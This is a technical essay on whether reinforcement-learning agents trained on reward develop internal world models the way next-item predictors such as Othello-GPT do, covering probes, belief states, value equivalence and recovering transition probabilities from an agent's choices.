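# Do reward-trained agents build internal world models the way predictive models do?

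## Two ways of training and what counts as a world model

In machine learning, a world model is structure inside a system that represents the current state of its environment, how that environment will change, or both. The systems discussed here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce some measure of error or increase some measure of success. Networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence sometimes learn to represent the situation underlying the sequence. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. It is less settled whether networks trained only to earn reward do the same, partly because people use "world model" to mean different things.

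*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) helped popularize the term, and it describes a system in which the world model was a separate part. One network compressed each frame of a car-racing game, and another predicted the next compressed frame from the current one and the driver's action. Together they had about 4.8 million weights and learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, with no access to reward. A controller with 867 weights then learned to steer from reward alone, using the compressed frame and the predictor's memory as input. It averaged 906 points, compared with 632 when it had only the compressed frame. We know this system has a world model because its designers built one in. It is harder to tell whether a single network has one when it is trained entirely on reward and no part of it is set aside for prediction.

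### Learning from the next item

A sequence predictor reads items one after another (words, moves, video frames) and at each position outputs a probability for every item that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the item that really came. The usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, summed over the sequence:

error = − Σ log p(next item | all earlier items)

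The loss is 1 bit when the forecast gives the right item a probability of 50%, and about 6.6 bits when it gives 1%. Nobody has to label the data, because each position in a sequence supplies a new answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one answer carries at most log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 15.6. A video frame is a far larger target, with hundreds of thousands or millions of pixel values (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

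### Learning from reward

At each step, a reward-trained agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy, here a neural network, is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to an action.

Since an action can pay off much later, the quantity to maximise is a sum over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as

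G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away as 0.84, so dawdling costs a little. The value function gives the return to expect from a situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the contrast simply: reward measures performance at the moment, and value measures it in the long run. Many agents train a second output or a second network, the critic, to estimate value.

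The simplest way to train a policy on reward is the policy gradient, and on paper it looks a lot like prediction. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the two rules side by side for language models. Prediction moves the weights in the direction that makes the recorded items more probable:

Σ ∇ log p(item | earlier items)

(∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase.) The policy gradient makes the agent's own actions more probable, in proportion to the reward R that the whole episode earned:

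R × Σ ∇ log π(action | what the agent has seen)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Under this bare rule, a win reinforces every move in the game, including the blunders, and a loss leaves the weights unchanged. The good moves stand out from the rest only over many games. Working out which actions led to a delayed reward is called temporal credit assignment, which *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) describes as the biggest problem facing a reinforcement-learning agent.

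Reward gives a network less information than a full target does. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that policy-gradient training of a language model yields on the order of one bit per episode, while supervised training yields bits in proportion to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). By this estimate, when episodes run to thousands of tokens, reward provides roughly a thousand times less information per token. In one of the company's own runs, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yielded 320,000 bits in total, assuming one bit per attempt.

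Fewer bits need not mean slower progress on the task. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, argues that the single bit of reward is entirely about success, while nearly all of the predictor's bits concern details irrelevant to it. An experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this argument. They trained only 13 parameters of a language model that solved 76% of a set of school maths problems. Reward training raised the score to 91%, and next-token training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. But that model had already learned from a vast amount of text, so reward only had to steer it. An agent trained from scratch has to learn everything from reward, including perception, and the same blog post attributes the slow learning of such agents to the shortage of bits.

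The one-bit figure also applies to language models that receive a single verdict at the end, whereas many games give rewards along the way. In those games a critic can learn at every step, because its estimate for one situation should equal the reward that follows plus its estimate for the next situation. But it still has only one number to match at each step. A game-playing agent may see the same frames as a video predictor, but its error doesn't depend on every pixel of the next frame, as the predictor's does.

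Another difference is that a predictor usually learns from a fixed body of data, whereas an agent's actions determine what it sees next. If the agent's policy never leads it into some part of the environment, it gets no data about that part.

Reinforcement learning is *model-free* when no part of the agent is explicitly trained or built to predict the environment. The 1996 survey summarizes the approach as "Learn a controller without learning a model." The term describes the procedure, so a model-free agent could still come to encode a world model in its weights.

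How much an agent needs to remember depends on what it can observe. Under *partial observability*, the current observation does not reveal the whole state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could fit many locations, each requiring a different action. The agent therefore has to combine observations over time. The ideal summary is a *belief state*, the probability distribution over possible current states given all observations and actions so far.

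### Three claims under one name

Zhu remarks that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that one can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing one. It helps to split the idea into separate claims about a network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

One claim is that the network has a *state representation*, meaning that its internal activity encodes where the robot is on the floor plan. A stronger claim is that it has a *transition model*, meaning that something in the network encodes what each action would lead to. For example, it might encode that driving forward from the robot's current position ends at the sofa, and that turning left opens the way to the hall. A third claim is that the motor commands depend on the encoded position or consequences.

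An agent can have a state representation without having a transition model. For example, a robot could have a good turn stored for every location, and so depend heavily on its state representation, without encoding what any turn leads to. Planning, in the sense of comparing the predicted results of several actions before choosing one, requires a transition model that the network actually uses. Even strong evidence of a state representation therefore doesn't show that the network plans.

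Good performance alone does not establish any of the three. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table, and few people would call the table a model of the game. Trained networks can use *shortcuts*, rules that earn reward or predict well in training without tracking the state the task depends on.

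### A definition about states and a definition about transitions

Li and colleagues define a world model in terms of state only and leave the effects of actions to later work. Write w for the real state of the living room, α(w) for the camera image of it, f for the part of the network that turns the image into internal activity, and φ(w) for the robot's true position on the floor plan. The activity contains a world model if there is a readout g such that

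g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

This means that the position read out of the network approximately matches the actual position in the room. The readout g must come from a class of simple functions, usually linear ones (a weighted sum of the activity). Without this restriction, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the position itself.

They add conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute the position directly from the camera image. It is *emergent* if no such function can compute the position from the network's output either. This excludes networks trained to report their position, which would have to encode it. The model is *causal* if the encoded position predicts some aspect of what the network does.

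Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a taken in state s leads to state s′. The approximation must be within some bound ε of the true probability for every state and action. If the edge of a carpet stops the robot 20% of the time and the network's implied estimate is 25%, the error there is 0.05. They explicitly contrast this definition with work that uses the term for representations of state alone.

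A network that tracks the robot's position perfectly but encodes nothing about the effect of the motors has a world model under the first definition but not the second. Li and colleagues say they have watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and this difference in definitions must explain some of them.

Li and colleagues examine internal activity, whereas Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that their method works for any agent competent enough at a wide enough range of goals. They note that although the policy encodes a model, the proof does not show that the agent plans with it. Their method can also miss a model that examining internal activity might find, because an agent might encode its environment well and still choose badly.

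### Probes, and what they need beside them

The standard tool for looking inside a network is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the network's activity. An experimenter runs the trained network through many situations, records its activity in each, and labels each recording with that fact, such as whether the robot is in the kitchen. The experimenter then trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

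High probe accuracy means little without baselines to compare it with. The simplest baseline is always guessing the most common answer. Researchers should also train the same kind of probe on the raw input, since a network that merely passes its input along will keep all the information in it. A third baseline is a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but it transforms its input into a large number of values, from which a linear probe can often recover a good deal of information. If the probe does about as well on the random network as on the trained one, training has contributed little.

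Even a probe that beats these baselines can pick up a fact that the network never uses. Imagine an agent in a corridor that earns reward for standing on square 5. Its input consists of its position and the settings of two switches, and a lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Inside the network, one value h₁ holds the position and another value h₂ is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. The agent moves right when the score

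5 − h₁ + 0 × h₂

is positive, and left when it is negative. A probe reads the lamp from h₂ without a single mistake. A linear probe on the raw switches cannot do this, because no linear rule gets more than three of the four switch combinations right. By the usual standard the network has computed something that was not plainly there in its input. Yet the weight on h₂ is zero, and the lamp makes no difference to anything the agent does.

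Real networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. In a comparison on the full training set, starting with random representations instead reduced accuracy for the same type of network from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

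To find out whether a network uses a fact, experimenters need an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change the network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the corridor, changing the agent's h₁ from 3 to 7 turns it around, while switching h₂ from 1 to 0 does not affect its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a real case, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding that neuron at one made the network write positive text, and holding it at zero made the text negative.

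A positive result of this kind is much better evidence than a probe alone, but it shows only that the agent uses the thing that was altered. If changing the encoded position makes the robot turn, that is evidence about how it represents state, not about whether it has a transition model. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, several layers can read and write the same information, so an edit at one layer may not be enough. Richens and colleagues have a more basic worry, that expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an altered representation already comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. That seems fair as a warning about interpretation, but researchers can still measure whether behaviour shifts in the predicted direction, and it may not.

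### When the state is already in the input

The two kinds of training are hard to compare mainly because the networks receive different inputs. A sequence predictor that reads move lists never receives the board. Whether a knight stands on a given square at move 30 depends on whether one went there, whether it left again and whether anything captured it, so a network whose activity encodes the answer must have kept track of these events. Most game-playing agents receive the position itself, as a grid with an entry for every piece on every square, so the knight's location is already in the input. A probe will find it in the agent's activity and would probably find it in a network with random weights too, so the result is almost no evidence of what the agent has learned from reward. Such a representation fails Li and colleagues' condition that it be learned.

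Comparing published probe results for a move-list predictor and a board-game agent cannot establish whether the training signal explains their differences or similarities, because the networks also receive different inputs. A clean comparison would give both networks the same input and change only what they learn from.

Short of that, two kinds of fact are worth probing for in a reward-trained agent. Some facts, such as which square a piece will occupy several moves from now, are not simple functions of the visible board. Others, as in the maze, are missing from the current observation, so the agent can get them only from memory. When an agent has memory, the raw-input baseline has to include its past observations as well as the latest one. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens as a mathematical reason for caution here. For a smooth system described by n numbers, 2n + 1 successive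 readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth distortion. Information that seems to come from a map the agent built up in memory may therefore already be present in its last few observations.

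## What prediction and reward each require a model to remember

An agent that can't see the whole state has to remember something about its past observations and actions, and this history grows with every step. A network with limited memory must compress the history by treating some different histories as the same. What the network has to output determines which histories it can merge without loss. We can therefore compare in theory what prediction and reward require it to remember, before looking inside any trained network.

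### The belief state

The natural benchmark is the belief state. Write b(s) for the probability that it gives to state s. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating it. After the agent takes action a and then observes o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

where the sum runs over all the old states s. T(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, and O(o′ | s′) is the probability of seeing o′ in state s′. N is the total of the numerator over all s′, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum works out where the action has probably taken the agent, and the factor O then favours the states that best explain what it now sees.

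Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is equally likely to be in the hall or the kitchen, and it drives forward. From the hall it reaches the kitchen 80% of the time, and otherwise the edge of a carpet stops it. In the kitchen a wall keeps it where it is. Before it uses its camera, its probability of being in the kitchen is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Then the camera detects a wooden floor, which happens 80% of the time in the hall but only 10% of the time in the kitchen, where the light is bad. Multiplying the probability of each room by the probability of detecting wood there gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the hall and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the kitchen. Dividing both by their sum, 0.17, gives 47% and 53%, so one surprising image has reversed most of the increase from 50% to 90% that came from driving.

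The belief is enough for acting optimally because the future depends on the past only through the current state. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same chances of every later observation and reward after either of them. Lambrechts and colleagues express this with the action value Q, the return to expect from taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(history, a) = Q(belief, a)

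An agent that picks the action with the highest Q can therefore discard the history without doing any worse. It can update its belief using only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation.

Computing the belief exactly requires knowing T and O, which a model-free agent is not given, and the sums become intractable when there are very many states. In practice the agent often has a recurrent network, which computes each new memory from the old one, the last action and the new observation, just as the belief update computes each new belief. Lambrechts and colleagues found that such memories come to carry information about the belief during reward training.

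A network that tracked the belief exactly would also have to encode something about transitions, because its weights would reproduce the effect of T for the action just taken. This would not amount to planning, since the robot could update its belief about where it is after driving forward without comparing that action with a left turn.

### Summaries that keep less than the belief

The belief is sufficient, but it is often far more than an agent needs. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares smaller summaries. It defines each kind by a condition on the encoder φ, the part of a network that turns a history h into a summary z = φ(h).

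A summary is sufficient for acting if any two histories that share it also share an optimal action. It is sufficient for action values if histories that share it also have the same Q-value for every action. A *self-predictive* summary must also predict, given an action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. An *observation-predictive* summary must predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation, and the network must be able to update it using only the latest action and observation. Ni and colleagues equate this last kind with the belief state.

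They prove that these conditions form an order:

observation-predictive ⪰ self-predictive ⪰ action values ⪰ optimal action

A summary that meets one condition also meets every condition to its right, but may not meet those to its left. If you know the value of every action, you know which is best. If you can predict each reward and each next summary, you can add up the rewards to get the values. If you can predict the next observation, and can compute the next summary from that observation, you can predict the next summary.

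A summary can preserve value without being self-predictive. Suppose one situation pays 1 coin now and nothing later, and another pays nothing now and 2 coins one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, both are worth 1 coin, so a summary that only has to preserve value can merge them, while a self-predictive summary must keep them separate because their immediate rewards differ.

The reward condition also does important work in the definition of a self-predictive summary. Without it, an encoder could map every history to the same constant, predict that constant perfectly forever, and contain no information at all. Ni and colleagues prove that correct action values can do the same job as the reward condition. If z yields the right values and predicts the next summary z′, then the expected reward follows by subtraction:

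reward = Q(z, a) − γ × E[ max Q(z′, a′) ]

where E is the average over the possible next summaries and the maximum is over the next action a′. In principle, then, a model-free agent can reach the self-predictive level with one auxiliary prediction loss, an extra training signal for predicting its own next summary. It never has to predict a pixel. Without such a loss, Ni and colleagues classify recurrent model-free agents as learning only a summary sufficient for action values, and even this describes the optimum, which a particular training run may not reach.

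### Counting the bits

A two-step example makes the differences easy to count. The agent starts in a room with an arrow that points left or right (1 bit), a lamp in one of four colours (2 bits) and wallpaper in one of eight patterns (3 bits). All three are random and independent, with every option equally likely. The agent then moves to a bare junction, where it can see none of them, and turns left or right. Turning the way the arrow pointed earns 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins, depending on the lamp's colour, and turning the other way earns nothing. Either turn leads to a final room with the same wallpaper as the first, where the episode ends.

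To act optimally at the junction, an agent needs to remember only the arrow. If it forgets the arrow, it has to guess, which cuts its average earnings from 2.5 coins to 1.25. Forgetting the lamp or the wallpaper does not reduce its earnings.

Action values require remembering the lamp's colour as well, because they specify what each turn is worth, such as 3 coins for left and 0 for right. Two arrows and four colours make eight combinations, or 3 bits. An observation predictor in Ni and colleagues' sense has to predict both the expected reward of each turn and what the last room will look like, which takes all 6 bits. If it didn't remember the wallpaper, it could do no better than give each pattern a probability of 1/8, and its error would be 3 bits higher in each episode.

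| What the network must output at the junction | What it must remember | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action | arrow | 1 |
| Value of the situation | lamp | 2 |
| Value of each action | arrow, lamp | 3 |
| Expected reward and its own next summary | arrow, lamp | 3 |
| Next observation only | wallpaper | 3 |
| Expected reward and next observation | arrow, lamp, wallpaper | 6 |

The second row matters in practice because many critics estimate only the value of a situation, not the value of each action. If the agent is going to turn the right way, its reward depends only on the lamp. So the critic has to remember only the lamp, and the policy only the arrow. Designers often have the policy and the critic share most of one network, and the shared layers then have to keep both. A probe that finds the lamp in those layers may have found information that only the critic uses. Deleting the critic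 after training would not change how the agent acts.

### Prediction forgets things too

An ideal predictor also drops anything that makes no difference to what it has to predict, so the order doesn't show that prediction always requires remembering more than reward does. If the first room had a poster that never appeared again and affected nothing else, none of the networks in the table would need to remember it.

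A predictor may also discard information that the policy needs. Ni and colleagues' observation predictor also predicts reward. If it predicted only observations, it would need to remember just the 3 bits of the wallpaper instead of 6 bits. The arrow and the lamp never affect a later observation, so even a perfect predictor could discard them, and an agent that had to rely on the predictor's memory would have to guess at the junction.

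What a sequence predictor has to remember depends on what the sequence contains and who produced it. If the sequence includes the actions of someone who follows the arrow at the junction, the arrow becomes useful again, and a network that has to predict both the turn and the wallpaper needs to remember 4 bits. If the recorded turns were random, it would need only 3.

The same thing happens in Othello, where the sequence is a list of moves. Players place discs to trap lines of their opponent's discs, which then change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. If two different orders of play lead to the same board with the same player to move, they allow the same continuations, so a network that learns to predict random legal moves can discard the order and keep the board. This makes the board natural for the network to encode, but it doesn't always need the whole board. When only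 one square is empty, whether a player can move there depends only on the discs in line with it. A value function needs the count of all the discs because that count decides the winner, but predicting legal moves doesn't require it.

### Models that are right about value and wrong about the world

So far the comparison has been about memory of the current state. A similar question applies to transition models. How accurate must one be if an agent uses it only to estimate values?

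Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for agents that explicitly learn a model of rewards and transitions. Such an agent can evaluate a policy by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update. It takes a provisional estimate v of how good each state is and replaces it with

new v(s) = E[ reward + γ v(s′) ]

where the average is over the policy's actions and the states s′ to which they lead. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v, if both models give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets.

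A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every transition. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the value function v assigns 4 to X and 0 to Y. A false model predicts that the action always leads to a third state, Z, to which v assigns 2. The expected value is 2 under both models, so if they also agree about the immediate reward, they produce the same update. An agent planning with the false model would correctly estimate the action's value despite predicting the wrong next state.

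It gets harder for a false model to match the true one's values as more policies and functions are added. If a second function also rates X at 4 and Y at 0 but rates Z at 3, the false model gives 3 and the true one gives 2. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. If every policy and every function is included, only the true model is left.

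They also bound how fast the set shrinks as policies and functions are added, assuming the rewards are known. With S states, A actions, m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions, the value-equivalent transition tables have at most S × (S × A − m × k) degrees of freedom. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition table has 400 entries. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200 degrees of freedom, and four policies and ten functions leave none. An agent's model is therefore only loosely constrained by one narrow task, but it may have to be accurate if the agent must evaluate many different things.

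Grimm and colleagues also argue against ordinary prediction. When a model is too small to describe everything, the one that best predicts transitions may give wrong values, even though another model of the same size would give correct ones. The same happens at the junction, where a 3-bit memory scored on predicting observations uses all its bits on the wallpaper, while a 3-bit memory holding the arrow and the lamp would be enough to get every action value right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the general point that classical methods ignore how the agent will use its model, and so may put effort into irrelevant parts of the environment.

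Grimm and colleagues propose that the value equivalence principle explains the success of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. The principle applies less directly to model-free agents, which may have no transition model. If reward training produces a transition model inside such an agent, value equivalence is a reason to think the model could be accurate about what affects reward and unreliable about everything else.

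### The "win" button

A discussion on an AI safety forum considered whether reward training leaves a network with only this minimum, after a researcher remarked that a model "trained to be good at Othello" seemed to have a much worse world model than one trained to make legal moves. A reader suggested fixing this by training a network on legal moves first, then freezing those weights and training extra layers on top to play well.

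One commenter expected this to fail in the limit. Othello is deterministic and players can see the whole board, so the commenter argued that all fully trained agents must converge on the same optimal solution and ignore any part of the board that doesn't affect reward. Freezing a world model into the lower layers would not help, in the commenter's view, because the agent could stop paying attention to it. As a thought experiment, the commenter imagined adding a "win" button to Othello that the agent may press on its first turn. The optimal agent would press it and would not need to know anything about the rest of the game.

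The commenter's other example was chess endgame databases, which store the best result for every position with only a few pieces left. They allow perfect play in those positions but contain nothing like a human concept of chess. Looking up an answer doesn't require whatever model of the rules the programmers used to compute the databases.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was sceptical and asked for results showing that deep reinforcement learning converges in this strong sense, and why it wouldn't matter that real training stops early. Turner also pointed out that many settings of the weights can implement the same optimal policy, some with a world model and others with rules of thumb. Turner thought the more relevant question was which internal mechanisms training tends to produce from a given starting network, and convergence theorems probably can't answer it.

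Turner also objected to the wording, because saying that an agent "only wants" reward confuses the learning process, which adjusts weights according to reward, with the network it produces. This distinction is a theme of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner later added a note limiting the essay's scope to model-free policy gradient methods. The learning process doesn't need information about the unused squares of a board, but the finished network may still contain traces of them.

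The commenter then qualified this view, expecting most agents outside simple problems to stop before fully converging and to keep traces of earlier learning. A large language model controlling a robot would probably never lose most of its knowledge of the world, but a small, fast model distilled from it for the same job might lose a lot more.

I think the win button proves something narrower than the commenter wanted. It shows that optimal play can require no memory, however rich the environment is, but not that an optimal agent must be ignorant. An agent that plays a thousand ordinary games before first trying the button might learn a good deal about Othello, and the reward doesn't penalise it for keeping that knowledge. The corridor agent that has a perfect record of the lamp but gives it zero weight is a similar case. Real Othello also has no button, and choosing a good move can depend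 on discs all over the board.

### The Othello model had no reward

Othello-GPT, the model that started the argument, was introduced in *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). The paper describes two networks with the same architecture. One learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other from 80% of a set of about 140,500 championship games between human experts. Both were trained to predict the next move, and neither ever received a reward for winning. The paper states explicitly that the researchers did not train the model to make good moves.

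The random-game network tracked the board more accurately than the championship network. A non-linear probe (a small two-layer network) misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the random-game network and 9.4% at the best layer of the championship network. The error for an untrained network was about 25% to 26%, so the championship network had still learned to track much of the board. Its top-ranked next move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network.

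This compares two sequence predictors, so it isn't evidence about reward. Testing the effect of reward would require training a network to win. The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of expert play. The random-game network had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from, and those games covered a wider range of positions than experts usually reach. Either difference could explain the expert-game network's poorer board representation, and so could the difference between skilled and random moves. Separating these explanations would require at least training on equal numbers of both kinds of game.

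The championship network does illustrate Turner's point about unfinished training. It ranked an illegal move first in about one of every 19 predictions, which a perfect predictor of expert games would never do. Theorems about what an ideal predictor must remember therefore don't apply to this network.

### From a minimum to a trained network

Ni and colleagues note that their ordering does not address how a network would learn any of these summaries. The conditions specify the least a network must remember to perform perfectly. Gradient descent can produce a network that remembers less and still scores well, if a shortcut works in nearly all of its training situations. It can also produce one that remembers more, because the objective rarely penalizes extra information. For example, the networks trained on tasks where the tense of a sentence was useless still encoded it.

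Reward-trained agents are under some pressure to keep only the information they need. Echchahed and Castro (2025) write in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too little information in a representation prevents an agent from reaching the optimal policy, while too much can slow learning down. But slower learning is a much weaker pressure than lost reward, and how much unneeded information it removes presumably depends on the network's size, its starting weights and how long training lasts. An agent that always turns the correct way at the junction might be storing one bit or all six, and watching it turn wouldn't reveal which.

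## What a competent agent's choices reveal about its environment

A single choice reveals little about what an agent knows, but the choices of an agent that can pursue many different goals show which outcomes it treats as likely. Richens and colleagues give a method for recovering transition probabilities from such choices. It needs only the agent's first move after an observer sets each goal.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the true state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The policy takes a goal and the history as input, and the same input always produces the same action.

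A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a chain, such as reaching the kitchen and then returning to the charger, and a goal can offer a choice between several chains. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

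### Finding a probability from a series of bets

The robot vacuum cleaner from the earlier examples reaches the kitchen 80% of the time when it drives forward from the hall. Suppose an observer who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to turn left or right now, then drive forward from the hall ten times. If the robot turns left, it succeeds by reaching the kitchen at most 7 times. If it turns right, it succeeds by reaching the kitchen more than 7 times.

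The first turn is a bet. After it, the robot only has to keep returning to the hall and driving forward. There is no deadline, so it can always get back eventually, and its chance of winning the bet depends only on the transition probability and which way it turned. The probability of more than 7 successes in ten attempts is 68%, so the best agent turns right.

The observer then asks again with a higher threshold. The probability of more than 8 successes is only 38%, so a perfect agent now turns left. The agent switches at the median number of successes. It switches at 8 only if the true probability of success is between about 0.74 and 0.84, so the observer has already narrowed the probability to that range. The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state.

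An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but only where the worse bet isn't too much worse. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can still turn right at a threshold of 8, where turning right would succeed 38% of the time and turning left 62%, because 38% is more than half of 62%. It can't turn right at 9, where the success rates are 11% and 89%.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals (driving forward from the hall, and what happens next) and the opening turn uses one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For any depth above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

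|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. At δ = 0.9, where the agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best one, the same accuracy requires n = 901. Even such a poor agent's choices are informative because a lopsided bet becomes very unlikely to succeed as the number of attempts grows. In 450 attempts at a 50% transition, more than 260 successes occur in fewer than one run in a thousand, so an agent that bet on them would succeed far less than a tenth as often as the best one.

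The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.015. This is larger than P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

The proof requires the agent to be good only at the threshold questions, not at every goal of depth n. That can still be a lot of questions. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and 50 thresholds for each make 100,000 questions. A binary search over the thresholds would cut this to about 12,000.

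### Goals that end at the next step

This method fails if all of an agent's goals end at the next step, and so would any other. Richens and colleagues prove that even the optimal choices of such an agent put no bound on any transition probability. A robot that has to be in the kitchen at the next step should drive forward whether that works 80% of the time or 8%, as long as no other action works better.

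In the environments used in the proof, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and any set of choices fits any value of the probability. Longer goals avoid this problem by making the agent count. A threshold forces it to compare a transition with a number, not just with another action.

### A test on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

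For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but increasing it to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031. Most of the remaining error presumably came from the agents themselves, and greater depth can't extract a more accurate model than the one an agent acts on.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked as long as the agent did well on average. This is useful because few real agents would meet the theorem's condition on every goal.

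However, the experiment is not evidence about reward training, because the agents were model-based and so already known to have a transition model. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to plan its answers. Recovering the probabilities was still a real test of the extraction method, which used only those answers.

### Agents that randomise and agents that cannot see the state

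Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets succeeds half the time whatever the threshold. Since the best agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-flipper's failure rate on these questions never exceeds 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Below 0.5, the theorem holds with a looser bound. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

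Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The ten-attempt goal offers 1,024 chains, one for every possible order of successes and failures. The simpler goals offer only two, a run of successes or a run of failures. A perfect robot prefers seven successes in a row (21% likely) to a single failure (20%), but a single failure to eight successes in a row (17%). These two choices put the probability of success between about 0.797 and 0.812. The theorem therefore covers agents with narrower abilities than the original proof required.

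The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The same bound holds, but the goals still refer to true states and have no deadline, so moving at random is an optimal way to pursue them. A robot that wanders long enough will drive forward from the hall as often as the goal requires, even if it can't recognise the hall, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs knowledge only for the opening bet, so it must have information about transitions but doesn't need to know its current state.

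Cifuentes points this out, and adds that penalising slowness might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals refer to observations. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those probabilities from the policy.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with memory more directly. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions, and the environment then carries out the actions. Suppose the robot faces the same door after two different histories. After one, driving forward leads to the kitchen 90% of the time, and after the other only 10%. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, it makes the same bet after both and is right half the time on average, when it could have been right 90% of the time. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent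 whose bets are good enough on average cannot have a memory that merges histories calling for opposite, confident bets.

Like the comparison of memory requirements by Ni and colleagues, this result concerns what the agent must remember, but it doesn't assume perfect performance. It holds even if the agent fails completely on a few goals, because it averages over goals. However, a simple bet shows only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. A robot should bet the same way whether the event's probability is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined even if the agent is optimal. An observer can recover them by offering the agent choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds, and seeing where its preference changes.

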